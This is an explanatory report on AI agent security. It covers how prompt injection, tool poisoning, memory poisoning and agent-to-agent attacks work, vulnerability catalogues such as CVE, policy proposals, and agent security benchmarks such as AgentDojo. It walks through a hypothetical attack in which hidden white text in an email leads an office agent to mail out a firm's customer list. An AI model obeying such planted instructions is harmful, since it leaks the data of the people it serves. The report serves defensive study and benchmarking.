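# Security benchmarks and a common vulnerability catalogue for AI agents

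## How agents are attacked and what security teams share about ordinary software

An AI agent is a system built on one or more language models that pursues a goal over several steps, using tools and often memory. Agents now answer mail, write and run code, and query company databases, usually with the permissions of the person they work for. Much of the text they read comes from strangers, who can sometimes take over an agent by wording that text carefully. For ordinary software, security teams share what they know about flaws and attacks in public lists. The best known is Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), founded in 1999. Since 2025, researchers and security companies have called for similar resources for agents: common security benchmarks, a catalogue of agent vulnerabilities modelled on CVE, and an extension of MITRE ATLAS, a public knowledge base of attacks on AI systems.

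### The parts of an agent

*Achieving a Secure AI Agent Ecosystem* (Nichols, Nevo and Greaves, 2025) considers a single technical definition of an agent impractical for security work. It treats an agent as a set of connected elements, at least one of them a language model, so that an analyst can examine each element and connection separately. Five elements matter here. The model produces text. The instructions set the model's task. The developer writes standing instructions, called the system prompt, and the user adds a request. Tools are functions the agent can trigger, such as searching a mailbox or running a command. Memory carries notes from one task to the next, and permissions determine what the tools can access or change. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026), joint guidance from agencies in five countries, has a similar list: model, tools,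 data sources, memory and planning workflows.

A conventional program connects these parts and runs a loop. It combines the instructions, descriptions of the available tools, any relevant memories and the results so far into one long text and passes it to the model. The model returns either an answer or a tool call, a short structured text with the name of a tool and its inputs. The program executes the call, adds the result to the text and repeats the loop. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data. Whoever runs an MCP server writes the tool descriptions that the model reads.

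### Why a model cannot reliably keep instructions and data apart

The model receives everything in that long text as a single sequence of tokens, or word fragments. The developer's rules deserve far more trust than a stranger's email, but *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) explains that the same layers of the network process both, with no hard boundary in the architecture between them. Prompt injection exploits this lack of a boundary, using text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. The attacker can type the text to the model (direct injection) or put it in data the agent reads, such as an email, a web page or a shared document (indirect injection).

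Security engineers often compare prompt injection with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that the comparison is dangerous because SQL injection has a proper fix. With parameterised queries, a developer sends the command and the user's entry separately, so the database can never interpret the entry as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next token from all the tokens so far.

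As partial remedies, developers can wrap outside text in markers, label it as untrusted, or train the model to rank the system prompt above anything that arrives later. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls delimiters and role labels useful engineering but says they create no hard security boundary. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) finds that published defences only reduce the risk, by amounts that are hard to compare because each study uses its own agents, attacks and criteria for success.

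David C therefore prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a privileged program that a less privileged party tricks into acting on its behalf. He expects that developers may never fully prevent language models from being tricked this way, and says they should limit what a tricked model can do. His forecast concerns current designs, and researchers are still working on stronger ones, including separate policy engines that decide which content may authorise an action.

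### One attack, step by step

MailClerk 4.1 is a hypothetical office agent that one company sells and that runs on another company's model. A small firm has given it permission to read an employee's mailbox, open shared files and send mail in the employee's name.

The attacker, who has no account at the firm, sends the employee an ordinary-looking question about an invoice. Below the signature, he adds a paragraph in white text on a white background, addressed to any assistant that handles the message. In it, he asks for the current customer list in reply and presents the request as a verification step.

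The next morning, the employee asks MailClerk to go through the unread mail and draft answers. The program calls the mail-reading tool and adds the attacker's message to the model's input, alongside the system prompt and the employee's request. If the model treats the hidden paragraph as part of the job, it issues calls to search the shared files and then to email the list. The program checks whether MailClerk is allowed to send mail and, because it is, sends the list. The employee sees the draft replies.

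The harm came from combining untrusted text, private files and a tool that can send data out, without anyone breaking a password or exploiting a bug in the mail server. The hidden paragraph might also have had no effect, because an injection can be present in an agent's input without controlling what the agent does. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* separates the presence of an injection from its control over the agent for this reason. A filter that detects injected text doesn't show whether the attack would have worked. Real cases have been similar, including EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw that let attackers use a crafted email to extract data from Microsoft Copilot.

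Three related attacks enter by other doors:

- Tool poisoning places the hostile instructions in a tool's description or output. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) recounts a demonstration by the security firm Invariant Labs in which a harmless-looking MCP tool later changed its own description and so altered how the agent used a different, trusted tool.
- Memory poisoning plants false or hostile content in what the agent stores, so that it affects later tasks, long after the original message has gone.
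- In attacks between agents, one agent passes hostile instructions to another, or an outsider forges a message from a trusted agent. Chhabra, Datta and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Security*, cite tests in which 94.4% of agents were vulnerable to prompt injection and all of them to abuse of the trust between agents.

### What each kind of shared record is for

If the firm discovered the leak and several people wanted to write it down, they would need different records because they would be describing different things.

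A CVE record identifies one vulnerability, a flaw in a particular product or component that an attacker can exploit. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists weaknesses, the kinds of mistake that produce vulnerabilities. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a vulnerability's severity from 0 to 10, based on factors such as whether the attacker needs an account and how badly the attack compromises confidentiality. MITRE ATT&CK describes techniques, the methods attackers use to reach a goal, regardless of the product. ATLAS does the same for attacks on AI systems. A security benchmark for agents is a fixed set of tasks and attacks that measures how well an agent resists attack while doing its work. An incident database collects events that caused or nearly caused harm, whether or not anyone knows of a vulnerability behind them.

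| Shared record | What an entry describes | Possible entry for the MailClerk attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CVE | One vulnerability in a product | MailClerk 4.1 and earlier can send private files to outsiders on instructions in received mail |
| CWE | A kind of weakness | Failure to separate outside text from instructions when building a prompt |
| CVSS | Severity | 7.5 under version 3.1 if the scorer counts no user action; 6.5 if the employee's request counts as one |
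| ATT&CK and ATLAS | An attacker's technique | ATLAS: indirect prompt injection. ATT&CK: collecting files and moving them out of the firm |
| Security benchmark | Measured resistance | MailClerk 4.1 obeyed 12 of 200 planted instructions, an attack success rate of 6% |
| Incident database | An event | A firm lost its customer list on a given day after its office agent answered a hostile email |

Each entry can exist without the others. If a researcher had found the flaw before any attacker, there would be a CVE record but no incident. MailClerk could also have mailed the list to the wrong customer by mistake, which would be an incident, perhaps without a vulnerability. The technique stays in ATLAS after the supplier fixes MailClerk because attackers can try it on other products.

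Two careful analysts could fill in the weakness row for the MailClerk flaw with different numbers from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). CWE-1427, *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, seems the obvious match for any prompt injection. But according to its mapping notes, a different entry might fit when the real mistake was building prompts from third-party sources that should not have been trusted, as can happen in indirect injection.

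"Benchmark" is also ambiguous, because AI developers publish two kinds under names like "cybersecurity evaluation". In a benchmark of an agent's security, the agent is the target. AgentDojo, for example, tests prompt injection attacks and defences, and a high attack success rate means more risk for the agent's users. In a benchmark of hacking capability, the agent is the attacker and has to find and exploit flaws in a practice system. A high score means that it can do more damage for a malicious user, or more good for a defender. Nichols and colleagues put the two in separate parts of their research plan, one on protecting agents from compromise and one on protecting everyone else from malicious agents. A model's score on one is a poor guide to its score on the other, since an agent that easily breaks into servers may still follow an emailed instruction to hand over a customer list.

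### The path of an ordinary CVE

A researcher who finds a flaw in conventional software, such as a file-transfer program, works out how to trigger it and tells the supplier. If the supplier is a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), an organisation authorised to assign CVE IDs and publish records within a stated scope, it gets the first chance to assign an ID. There were more than 530 CNAs in August, according to Cybersecurity Dive (2026). A supplier that is not a CNA can request an ID from MITRE, the non-profit that maintains the CVE list and acts as a CNA of last resort. If the supplier refuses or does not answer, the researcher can ask MITRE directly.

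The CNA then judges whether the report describes a vulnerability and reserves an ID. The parties often agree to keep the flaw secret while the supplier writes a fix, although the programme imposes no particular disclosure policy. Once the CNA discloses the ID, the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) require it to publish the record within 72 hours and recommend doing so within 24. The record must identify at least one product as affected or possibly affected, describe the flaw in prose and link to at least one public reference. It must also state the type or cause of the flaw, or explain that the CNA does not yet know it. The rules recommend that the record also identify the fixed versions.

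The record typically appears within an hour in the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which the US standards institute NIST runs. Analysts there add a CWE number, a CVSS score if none exists, and a machine-readable list of affected products and versions, but only for flaws that attackers are known to exploit, software that the US federal government uses, and certain critical software. A company's scanner compares this list with the software on the company's machines, and an administrator installs the fixed version. The same ID connects the researcher's report, the supplier's advisory, the database entry and the scanner's warning.

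### Where agents strain the procedure

That procedure relies on a fixed version that people can name, a fault that anyone can reproduce, one supplier responsible for it, and a patch. All four conditions are harder to meet for the flaw described in a CVE record that Amazon published on 25 November 2026. The flaw affected Kiro Web, a hosted development environment with a coding agent. An outsider could run commands in a subscriber's environment through crafted content that the agent repeated back to the user.

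The record gives a range of dates, from 18 May to 30 October 2026, instead of version numbers. Dates can work for a hosted product, but hosting is not the only reason agents are hard to version. Nichols and colleagues point out that an agent combines several systems, each with its own versions, that small changes to a model's weights can change behaviour a great deal, and that memory alters the agent during use. Two firms could run MailClerk 4.1 on the same day and have agents that respond differently to the same email.

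Amazon said the Kiro Web flaw arose in combination with "specific models" and gave five examples, including DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5. A tester who tried the same content with a different model might not have reproduced the flaw. Even with an affected model, an attack can work on one attempt and fail on the next, because a model's output can vary between runs.

Other developers made those example models, but the flaw was in how Amazon's product handled their output, and Amazon fixed it. With MailClerk, it would be less clear who is responsible. The model's developer could train the model to resist such messages, MailClerk's supplier could block attachments to unknown addresses, and the firm could withdraw MailClerk's permission to send mail.

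Amazon made the repair on its own servers and told customers they didn't need to do anything, so the usual last steps, scanning and installing, were unnecessary. When a flaw comes from the model's basic confusion of instructions and data, a complete patch may not exist. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that model failures such as adversarial prompts resemble vulnerabilities but don't fit the CVE definition. NVIDIA publishes models, so it has an interest in whether such failures count as CVEs.

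Despite the strain, Amazon reserved the ID one day and published the record the next. It could classify the flaw as command injection, a familiar category, as well as under CWE-1427, the newer Common Weakness Enumeration entry for prompts, and there was ordinary software around the model to repair. By early December 2026, 32 CVE records cited CWE-1427. That count is slightly too high because one of the records concerns how IBM's operating system IBM i calls a library, which has nothing to do with language models. That record was probably meant to cite CWE-427, the entry for unsafe search paths.

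## What was asked for, and by whom

The main calls for shared infrastructure came between 2024 and early 2026, from a research workshop, a university group, a security company and US politicians. Their proposals overlap but cover several projects. A testing platform for agents, a list of flaws in models and a private channel for warnings would each need different people to build and run it.

### The workshop's plan

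The longest list of requests is in *Achieving a Secure AI Agent Ecosystem*, which Nichols and colleagues published in June 2025. It grew out of a workshop that brought together researchers from industry and universities. The hosts were Schmidt Sciences, which funds research, the think tank RAND and the security company Palo Alto Networks. The plan has three pillars:

- protecting an agent from outside attackers, and restoring trust in it after a compromise
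- protecting what the user has entrusted to the agent, including data, credentials and the goal itself, from misuse by the agent
- protecting everyone else from agents that someone has built to do harm.

The pillars contain ten security goals and 38 proposed actions. Only a few concern benchmarks or vulnerability records, and they are scattered through the document.

The authors ask for benchmarks that reveal security flaws and harmful behaviour before an agent goes into use. They want ways to generate many test cases and to revise them as attacks change. One difficulty they raise is keeping an agent from recognising that it is being tested. That may be easy for an agent with a narrow job, but it is much harder for a generally capable one.

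A separate request, under the pillar on malicious agents, is for a coalition to standardise tests of how well models can hack. The authors say existing tests are hard to reproduce or compare, and that each has become a one-off measurement. MailClerk's customers could not learn from even a perfect test of hacking ability how easily an email could hijack MailClerk. Johnson (2026), in *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*, reports that the US had no settled federal standard for testing models by October 2026, when Senators Cantwell and Rounds urged the administration to require safety standards and independent testing.

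Workshop participants repeatedly raised the more basic need for a standard environment in which to run any of these tests. Hundreds of benchmark datasets measure individual models, but an agent's behaviour also depends on the systems around it, such as an office network, a phone or a power grid. If one team tests a defence in a simulated mailbox and another tests a different one in a simulated web shop, nobody can tell whether the defence or the setting explains the difference in results.

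Nichols and colleagues therefore recommend a realistic sandbox, an isolated copy of such systems, that is public or easy to reproduce. They follow the example of reinforcement learning, where researchers test agents in simulated worlds such as chess or video games. They admit that realistic copies of some systems, such as a power grid's industrial controls, are difficult or impossible to obtain. They don't say who should build the sandbox or pay for it.

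### Versions and lists of parts

In the workshop's plan, the authors also ask for a versioning system for agents, so that defenders can trace a newly found vulnerability to the agents that have it. They suggest starting with the parts a developer can freeze: source code, settings, packaged software and the particular model the agent calls. For everything else, they would run the same tests on two agents and compare how the agents behave.

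MailClerk's supplier could, for example, publish a fixed identifier for version 4.1 together with its system prompt, tool list and model. That identifier would not cover the memories MailClerk had built up at one customer, which would show only in its behaviour. Comparing how two installations behave could reveal that they had come to differ, and on which tasks, but it could not prove that they were the same, because the tests might miss an email that only one of them would obey.

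A related request is for an agent bill of materials. A software bill of materials lists a program's components, so a company can quickly check whether it is running one with a known flaw. For agents, Nichols and colleagues would add the kind of information found in model cards, in which developers describe a model and its limits. They want the community to decide what each entry is for, such as tracing where a model came from, checking permissions or auditing guardrails, before drafting formats.

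CycloneDX and SPDX, two widely used formats for software bills of materials, could already describe models and datasets before the workshop's plan appeared. Agents are harder to list because their memory and permissions can change after the supplier has written the document. The authors also note that the bill of materials depends on versioning, because an entry that names a model without specifying its version is of little use to someone looking for a particular flaw.

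### What the workshop asked for on vulnerability records

Nichols and colleagues call the CVE system a core mechanism for warning defenders and explain what reports about AI would need to add, but they don't ask for a CVE for agents. They say the reports should go to the developers of the affected models as well as to security teams, because when no patch is available, the remedy may be retraining, a review of the training data or a new guardrail.

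They propose an independent global consortium that would assign standard IDs to new agents, maintain a taxonomy of malicious behaviour and provide platforms for members to share what they see. These IDs would identify agents, whereas a CVE ID identifies a flaw. The proposal is part of the pillar on malicious agents, so it would probably mainly help defenders recognise a hostile agent that someone else has already encountered. They mention MITRE ATLAS as an earlier attempt to make attacks on AI visible, but the request to extend it came from others.

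They worry more about attacks going unreported than about the format of the reports. Companies have little incentive and no duty to report attacks on AI, and organisations tend to pay for defences only after real-world attacks. A consortium with an excellent system of vulnerability IDs could still receive very few reports.

The workshop set no priorities among the 38 actions. The organisers left it to later meetings to decide which standards would help most and which security-critical tasks companies would be unlikely to fund. The list is a good overview of the work, but the actions have no owners or deadlines.

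### A small database of attacks on models

In *ATAG*, Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues (2025) at Ben-Gurion University in Israel set out to draw attack graphs for applications in which several agents work together. An attack graph shows how an intruder could move through a system by exploiting one flaw after another. For a conventional network, an analyst can take the known flaws from CVE. The group needed a similar catalogue for language models and multi-agent applications but found no standard one. The security organisation OWASP lists major risks for language models, but with only simple descriptions, and ATLAS lists techniques without tying them to model versions.

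They built the LLM vulnerability database (LVD), which had 44 records covering 37 model versions when they wrote the paper. They drew the records from three earlier papers and their own attacks. Each record is uniquely identified by its attack, model version and technique. Other fields include the tools and permissions the model had, the kind of harm, a severity score and, where the source reported one, the attack success rate. In one record, a single malicious file among the documents a small Llama 3 model consults causes it to disclose sensitive information. The attack succeeded 64% of the time and has a medium severity score of 4.0.

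The researchers tried their method on a trip planner with three agents. An instruction slipped into the user's request makes the first agent recommend a particular blog. The second agent reads the blog, including text hidden from human visitors, and the third sends the traveller to a place the attacker chose. The software looks up the model behind each agent in the LVD, applies rules about how one compromise enables the next, and draws the attack path. It estimates each agent's risk by multiplying the attack success rate by a measure of how many connections the agent has.

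The graphs captured every attack the group demonstrated in the trip planner and in an automated email responder, which is good evidence that an attack graph can express such attacks. But the group had written rules for those same scenarios, so the result is weak evidence that the software would find an attack path nobody had thought of.

The LVD also attaches a flaw to a model, whereas a CVE record usually starts with the product whose supplier could fix the problem. The LVD's key has no place for that product. An entry for the model inside MailClerk would apply to every other agent that used the model, including one that could not send mail. One entry can therefore serve as a warning to many suppliers, but a success rate measured with one set of tools may not hold for another.

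### Proposals to widen CVE and the NVD

Before either of these papers appeared, some members of Congress wanted the existing lists to cover AI. In May 2024, Senators Mark Warner and Thom Tillis introduced the Secure Artificial Intelligence Act, which would have required NIST to update the NVD for AI vulnerabilities. It would also have required the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which sponsors the CVE Program, to update that programme or develop a new process for voluntary reports. In September 2024, Representatives Deborah Ross, Jay Obernolte and Don Beyer introduced the AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act, which would have had NIST add AI vulnerabilities to the NVD and study voluntary reporting of incidents. The House science committee approved the second bill, but neither became law before that Congress ended in January 2025.

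Flaws in agent products have entered the CVE list anyway, under its ordinary rules, as Amazon's record for Kiro Web shows. The bills might have settled how to treat failures in the models themselves, a question that NVIDIA and others dispute.

Palo Alto Networks took up the idea again in January 2026 in *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI*. The paper argues that the CVE Program has dealt only with vulnerabilities and so leaves out malicious components, such as a model with a hidden backdoor or a dataset that an attacker has poisoned. A company that downloads a backdoored model may have no flaw in its own software to report, and the model itself is working as the attacker intended.

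Palo Alto Networks wants AI vulnerability standards inside CVE and similar systems because security teams already use them, and it expects this to be the fastest route to adoption. That is a sensible argument for keeping one set of identifiers, but the proposal is thin. It has no draft record format and no rule for when a model counts as malicious, and it covers attacks on machine-learning models without mentioning agents or prompt injection. The company also sells security products and co-hosted the 2025 workshop, and the workshop's lead author worked there, so its proposal and the workshop's plan are not independent signs of demand.

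### The government's information-sharing centre

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, or AI-ISAC. Similar centres already pass warnings between companies in industries such as water, finance and healthcare. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the plan gave the task jointly to Homeland Security, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The centre would mainly share warnings rather than catalogue flaws. A bank might hear through it about the attack on MailClerk within hours, whether or not the flaw ever received a public ID.

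In early February 2026, the AI info-sharing centre was still a "pre-decisional memo", according to Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official quoted in Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). He said he knew of no launch date. Officials were still discussing how to divide leadership between government and industry, and wanted to avoid copying what companies already had.

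Duplication was a reasonable worry. CISA (2025) had published a playbook for voluntarily sharing AI incidents and vulnerabilities six months before the Action Plan. The information technology industry has its own centre, and IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* responded to the plan by favouring the existing network. AI-ISAC's *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (2025) added to the confusion by announcing a separate organisation with the same name as the government's planned centre.

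In July 2026, the White House (2026) launched Gold Eagle, which looks similar but has a different purpose. This clearinghouse, set up under an executive order of 2 June, collects software vulnerabilities, coordinates checks on them and helps defenders decide what to patch first. Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026), a Reuters report, describes it as a way for AI developers and essential services to share flaws that advanced AI systems have found. Those flaws may be in any software. They could presumably include flaws in agent products, but the announcement has nothing specific to agents and doesn't mention the AI-ISAC.

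The day after that launch, Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, still argued for a new AI threat fusion centre. On 12 November, the White House's AI task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report attacks carried out with AI, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). Such attacks differ from attacks on a company's own agents, although one event can be both. CISA, the agency with the most experience of such reporting, had no visible part in the task force. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, cites experts who thought CISA's absence could hamper work with operators of critical infrastructure.

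### How far the requests had been met

In the table, "apparently" marks a judgement that rests on indirect evidence or on the lack of any announcement.

| Request | Who made it | Position by late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Security benchmarks to run before an agent goes into use | Nichols and colleagues | Partly met: public benchmarks such as AgentDojo exist, without a common standard |
| A standard testing environment | Nichols and colleagues | Apparently not met: a 2026 survey found that each study of defences used its own agents and attacks |
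| Standard tests of hacking capability | Nichols and colleagues | Apparently not met: two senators were still asking for federal testing standards in October 2026 |
| Agent versioning | Nichols and colleagues | Apparently not met: Amazon's record for Kiro Web had to use a range of dates |
| An agent bill of materials | Nichols and colleagues | Partly met: existing formats can describe models and datasets, but memory and permissions change during use |
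| A global consortium for agent IDs and threat intelligence | Nichols and colleagues | Apparently not met: no such consortium had been announced |
| A standard vulnerability database for language models and multi-agent applications | Gandhi and colleagues | Partly met: their own database had 44 records in 2025 |
| AI vulnerabilities in the NVD and CVE | Sponsors of the two 2024 bills | Partly met: the bills lapsed, but agent products such as Kiro Web receive CVE records |
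| Backdoored models and poisoned datasets in CVE | Palo Alto Networks | Apparently not met: they were outside the programme's scope in January 2026 |
| A government AI-ISAC | The AI Action Plan | Apparently not met: it was a draft memo with no launch date in February 2026 |

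## Choosing a security benchmark for an agent

Without a common standard, a company that wants to know how easily an email could hijack its agent has to choose among dozens of benchmarks. They differ in where the attack enters, whether the tools are real and what counts as success, so one model can look safer than another on one test and less safe on a different test. AgentDojo is a good example of how such tests work, since many later studies use it or build on it.

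### How AgentDojo runs a test

Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, built four simulated settings: an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and an online bank. Each has a set of tools and a state, meaning the data that the tools can read and change. The workspace, for instance, has an inbox, a calendar and a cloud drive full of invented data. One test in it runs as follows:

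1. The program loads the workspace and gives the agent a user task, such as counting the day's appointments.
2. It pairs that task with an injection task, which is the attacker's goal. One such goal is to have the user's Facebook security code sent to the attacker.
3. It turns the goal into a hostile message and inserts the message into data the agent will read. Each user task comes with a correct sequence of tool calls, which shows the program where the agent is likely to look.
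4. The agent works on the task in its usual loop.
5. Two short pieces of code inspect the results. One decides whether the agent completed the user's task, and the other whether it did what the attacker wanted.

Some benchmarks use a language model for the final grading. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided that because an injection that hijacks the agent might also hijack the judge. Code that looks for an email in the outbox can't be hijacked this way, but someone has to write a check for every task.

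The benchmark combines every user task in a setting with every attacker goal in that setting. The workspace setting had 40 user tasks and 6 attacker goals, making 240 cases, and the four settings together had 629. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) puts the current number at over 900. Part of the growth comes from *AgentDojo Inspect*, a US government version whose tasks involving mass data theft are now in the main benchmark.

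### Three rates to read together

AgentDojo produces three numbers:

- Benign utility is the share of user tasks the agent completes when nobody is attacking.
- Utility under attack is the share of attack cases in which the agent completes the user's task correctly and without harmful side effects.
- Attack success rate is the share of attack cases in which the agent does what the attacker wanted.

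Suppose MailClerk's supplier writes 20 user tasks and 5 attacker goals, then pairs each task with each goal to make 100 attack cases. With no attack, MailClerk completes 16 of the 20 tasks. Under attack, it completes the user's task without carrying out the attacker's goal in 70 cases, and it carries out the attacker's goal in 12. In the other 18 it does neither, perhaps because the hostile text disrupts its work and it stops early.

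| Agent | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MailClerk | 16 of 20 (80%) | 70 of 100 (70%) | 12 of 100 (12%) |
| An agent that does nothing | 0 of 20 (0%) | 0 of 100 (0%) | 0 of 100 (0%) |

An agent that ignores every request never sends a customer list to anyone, so it gets a perfect attack success rate of 0%. A buyer who saw only the last column would prefer it to MailClerk.

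Real agents can benefit from a milder form of the same effect. WASP is a benchmark in which hostile web content tries to divert agents that browse the web. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman et al., 2025) reports that simple injections diverted agents in up to 86% of cases, but attackers reached their final goal in at most 17%. WASP's developers call this "security by incompetence". The agents started the attacker's task but failed to finish it, and a more capable model might well succeed. AgentDojo can check for this problem by giving the agent the attacker's goal as an ordinary request. If the agent can't complete it even then, its failure under attack is poor evidence of resistance.

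The 100 cases are also less varied than they look because they contain only five attacker goals. An agent that always falls for one goal and never for the other four would have an attack success rate of 20%, as would an agent that falls for each goal one time in five. The supplier could perhaps protect the first agent by blocking a single action, but the second would need a broader fix. Results by attacker goal are therefore worth requesting along with the total.

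### The main benchmarks

In AgentDojo, the user is honest and the hostile text comes from someone else. AgentHarm and BrowserART instead test whether an agent carries out harmful requests from its own user, sometimes with a jailbreak (a prompt written to get around the model's safety training). Benchmarks such as CVE-Bench measure hacking ability, which neither of these kinds of test covers.

*ClashBench* (2026) and *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) report the sizes of several of the benchmarks below, and Shahriar and colleagues describe most of them.

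| Benchmark | Attack surface | Tools | Cases | Grading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AgentDojo | Tool output | Simulated | 629 at first, now over 900 | Code inspects the resulting state |
| AgentDyn | Tool output, in longer tasks | Simulated | 560 | Code checks, as in AgentDojo |
| InjecAgent | Tool output, in a single step | Simulated | 1,054 | Whether the model calls the attacker's tool |
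| Agent Security Bench (ASB) | Several, including memory | Simulated | 27 attack classes in 10 scenarios | Whether the agent uses the attacker's tool |
| AgentHarm | The user's own request | Simulated | 110 behaviours, 440 with variants | Scoring rules, partly applied by a judge model |
| BrowserART | The user's request to a browser agent | Imitation and real websites | 100 behaviours | Whether the agent pursues the harmful behaviour |
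| DoomArena | Chosen by the tester | Those of the environment under test | No fixed set | Depends on the environment |
| MCPTox | MCP tool descriptions | Descriptions from 45 live servers | 1,312 | Whether the agent follows the poisoned description |
| MCP Security Bench (MSB) | 12 kinds of attack through MCP | 405 tools, run through MCP | 2,000 | Attack success and task completion |
| OS-Harm | User requests, injections and the model's own errors on a desktop | Desktop applications | 150 | A judge model |

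The number of cases in a benchmark is a weak guide to its quality. InjecAgent has more cases than AgentDojo, but each one tests only the model's next step after a single hostile tool result, so the agent never has to plan or carry out a task. *AgentDyn* (2026) similarly criticises AgentDojo because its tasks average only about three steps. A real office agent may read dozens of messages before it acts, and a defence that works on short tasks may fail on much longer ones.

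Simulated tools are cheap, safe, and identical for every tester, but they can hide failures. Shahriar and colleagues report that RAS-Eval, a benchmark with 3,802 attack tasks, exposed 32 kinds of failure when agents used real tools and 16 in simulation. Real tools also carry risks. RedTeamCUA, a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, criticizes the OS-Harm benchmark for giving agents unrestricted web access during attacks, which could harm outsiders.

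They also object to OS-Harm's use of a model as the judge. The judge agreed fairly well with human graders, scoring 0.76 and 0.79 on F1, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1. But the judge also reads the injections, so that agreement could fall as injections improve. Debenedetti and colleagues used code instead of a judge model for the same reason.

A third recent option, MCP-SafetyBench, has 245 tasks for agents that use MCP. MCP-SafetyBench tested 13 models and found that attacks on the host, the program that connects the model to MCP servers, succeeded 82% of the time on average. Adding a safety prompt lowered the attack success rate by only 1.2 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

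### What 2026 models score

In 2024, the attacks in AgentDojo succeeded against the best agents in under 25% of cases, and those agents failed at many tasks with no attacker present. Those results are now out of date, and scores for current models come mostly from their developers, who test different things. VentureBeat's *Anthropic browser agent hijacked 31 percent before safeguards engaged* compares what four companies had published by mid-2026. A buyer can't rank the four from these documents. Anthropic reported injection tests for tool use, coding, computer use and browsing. OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5, from an internal test of connectors, which link the model to outside services. Google published no injection results for Gemini 3, and Meta used AgentDojo.

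Anthropic's figures are the most detailed. Several come from an indirect prompt injection (IPI) benchmark that the company developed with the security firm Gray Swan and government institutes in Britain and the United States. The benchmark has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, according to TechFeed, and replaced an older one on which Claude models had come to score too well for the results to be informative.

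| Model | Test | Attack success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | IPI benchmark | 0.2% on one attempt, 2.0% after 15 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | IPI benchmark | 2.6% after 15 attempts |
| Claude Fable 5 | IPI benchmark | 2.8% after 15 attempts |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | IPI benchmark | 0.5% on one attempt, 5.5% after 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic's browser test, 129 scenarios | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no added safeguards | 17.8% on one attempt, 78.6% by the 200th |
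| Gemini 3 Flash | AgentDojo, attack in tool output | 8.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | AgentDojo, same attack in tool description | 74.6% |

One company's models have improved substantially. The browser result covers only one product and 129 scenarios, though The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* presents it as a possible solution.

A score can depend heavily on the number of attempts. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. In a graphical interface, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases by the 200th attempt, or 57.1% with safeguards on. If each attempt had independently had a 17.8% chance of success, a breach would have been almost certain within 25 attempts. But about a fifth of the cases without safeguards apparently withstood all 200, so the average combines vulnerable cases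 with resistant ones.

The last two rows of the table come from Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*. They ran 13 models on AgentDojo and placed the same hostile text in either a tool's output or its description, with everything else unchanged. GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, showed the opposite pattern from Gemini 3 Flash, with 54.9% for output and 6.8% for descriptions. Of the 78 pairs of models, 35 reversed their order when the text moved.

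Testing only tool output understated the higher of a model's two rates by 9.1 percentage points on average, but the median was only 1.4. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 accounted for most of the difference, so not every model has a large hidden weakness. The results for defences are probably more useful in practice. Repeating the user's instruction, or marking outside text as untrusted, greatly reduced attacks through tool output but left far more exposure through descriptions. A filter that examined the descriptions worked against both kinds of attack.

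Resistance to injected text is also weak evidence of how an agent will treat a malicious user. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection test. But when Anthropic tested it as an agent without the production safeguards, it refused a smaller share of malicious requests than any other model in the comparison.

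### Many benchmarks, little in common

Shahriar and colleagues found 124 benchmarks and datasets in the research on attacks against agents, 93 of which appeared in only one paper. Of the 31 that appeared in more than one, only AgentDojo, InjecAgent, AgentHarm and BrowserART were built solely for agent security. The other 27 were general tests of ability or older safety tests for chatbots.

The count probably makes the field look somewhat more scattered than it is, because it includes ordinary datasets and because a benchmark published last spring has had little time to be reused. But the field is still scattered enough that anyone who wants to compare two defences usually has to rerun both.

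A shared metric doesn't solve the problem either, because researchers define attack success differently. AgentPoison, an attack on an agent's memory or knowledge base, succeeded 81.2% of the time if success meant that the agent retrieved the poisoned entry, and 62.6% if the agent also had to act on it. Two papers both reported an average rate of 84.30%, but for different events in different sets of tests. Of the 86 papers on threats, 66 gave an attack success rate or something similar as their main result, but only 19 of those also reported how well the agent did its work under the same attack. In the other 47, an agent could have a low attack success rate simply because it does nothing.

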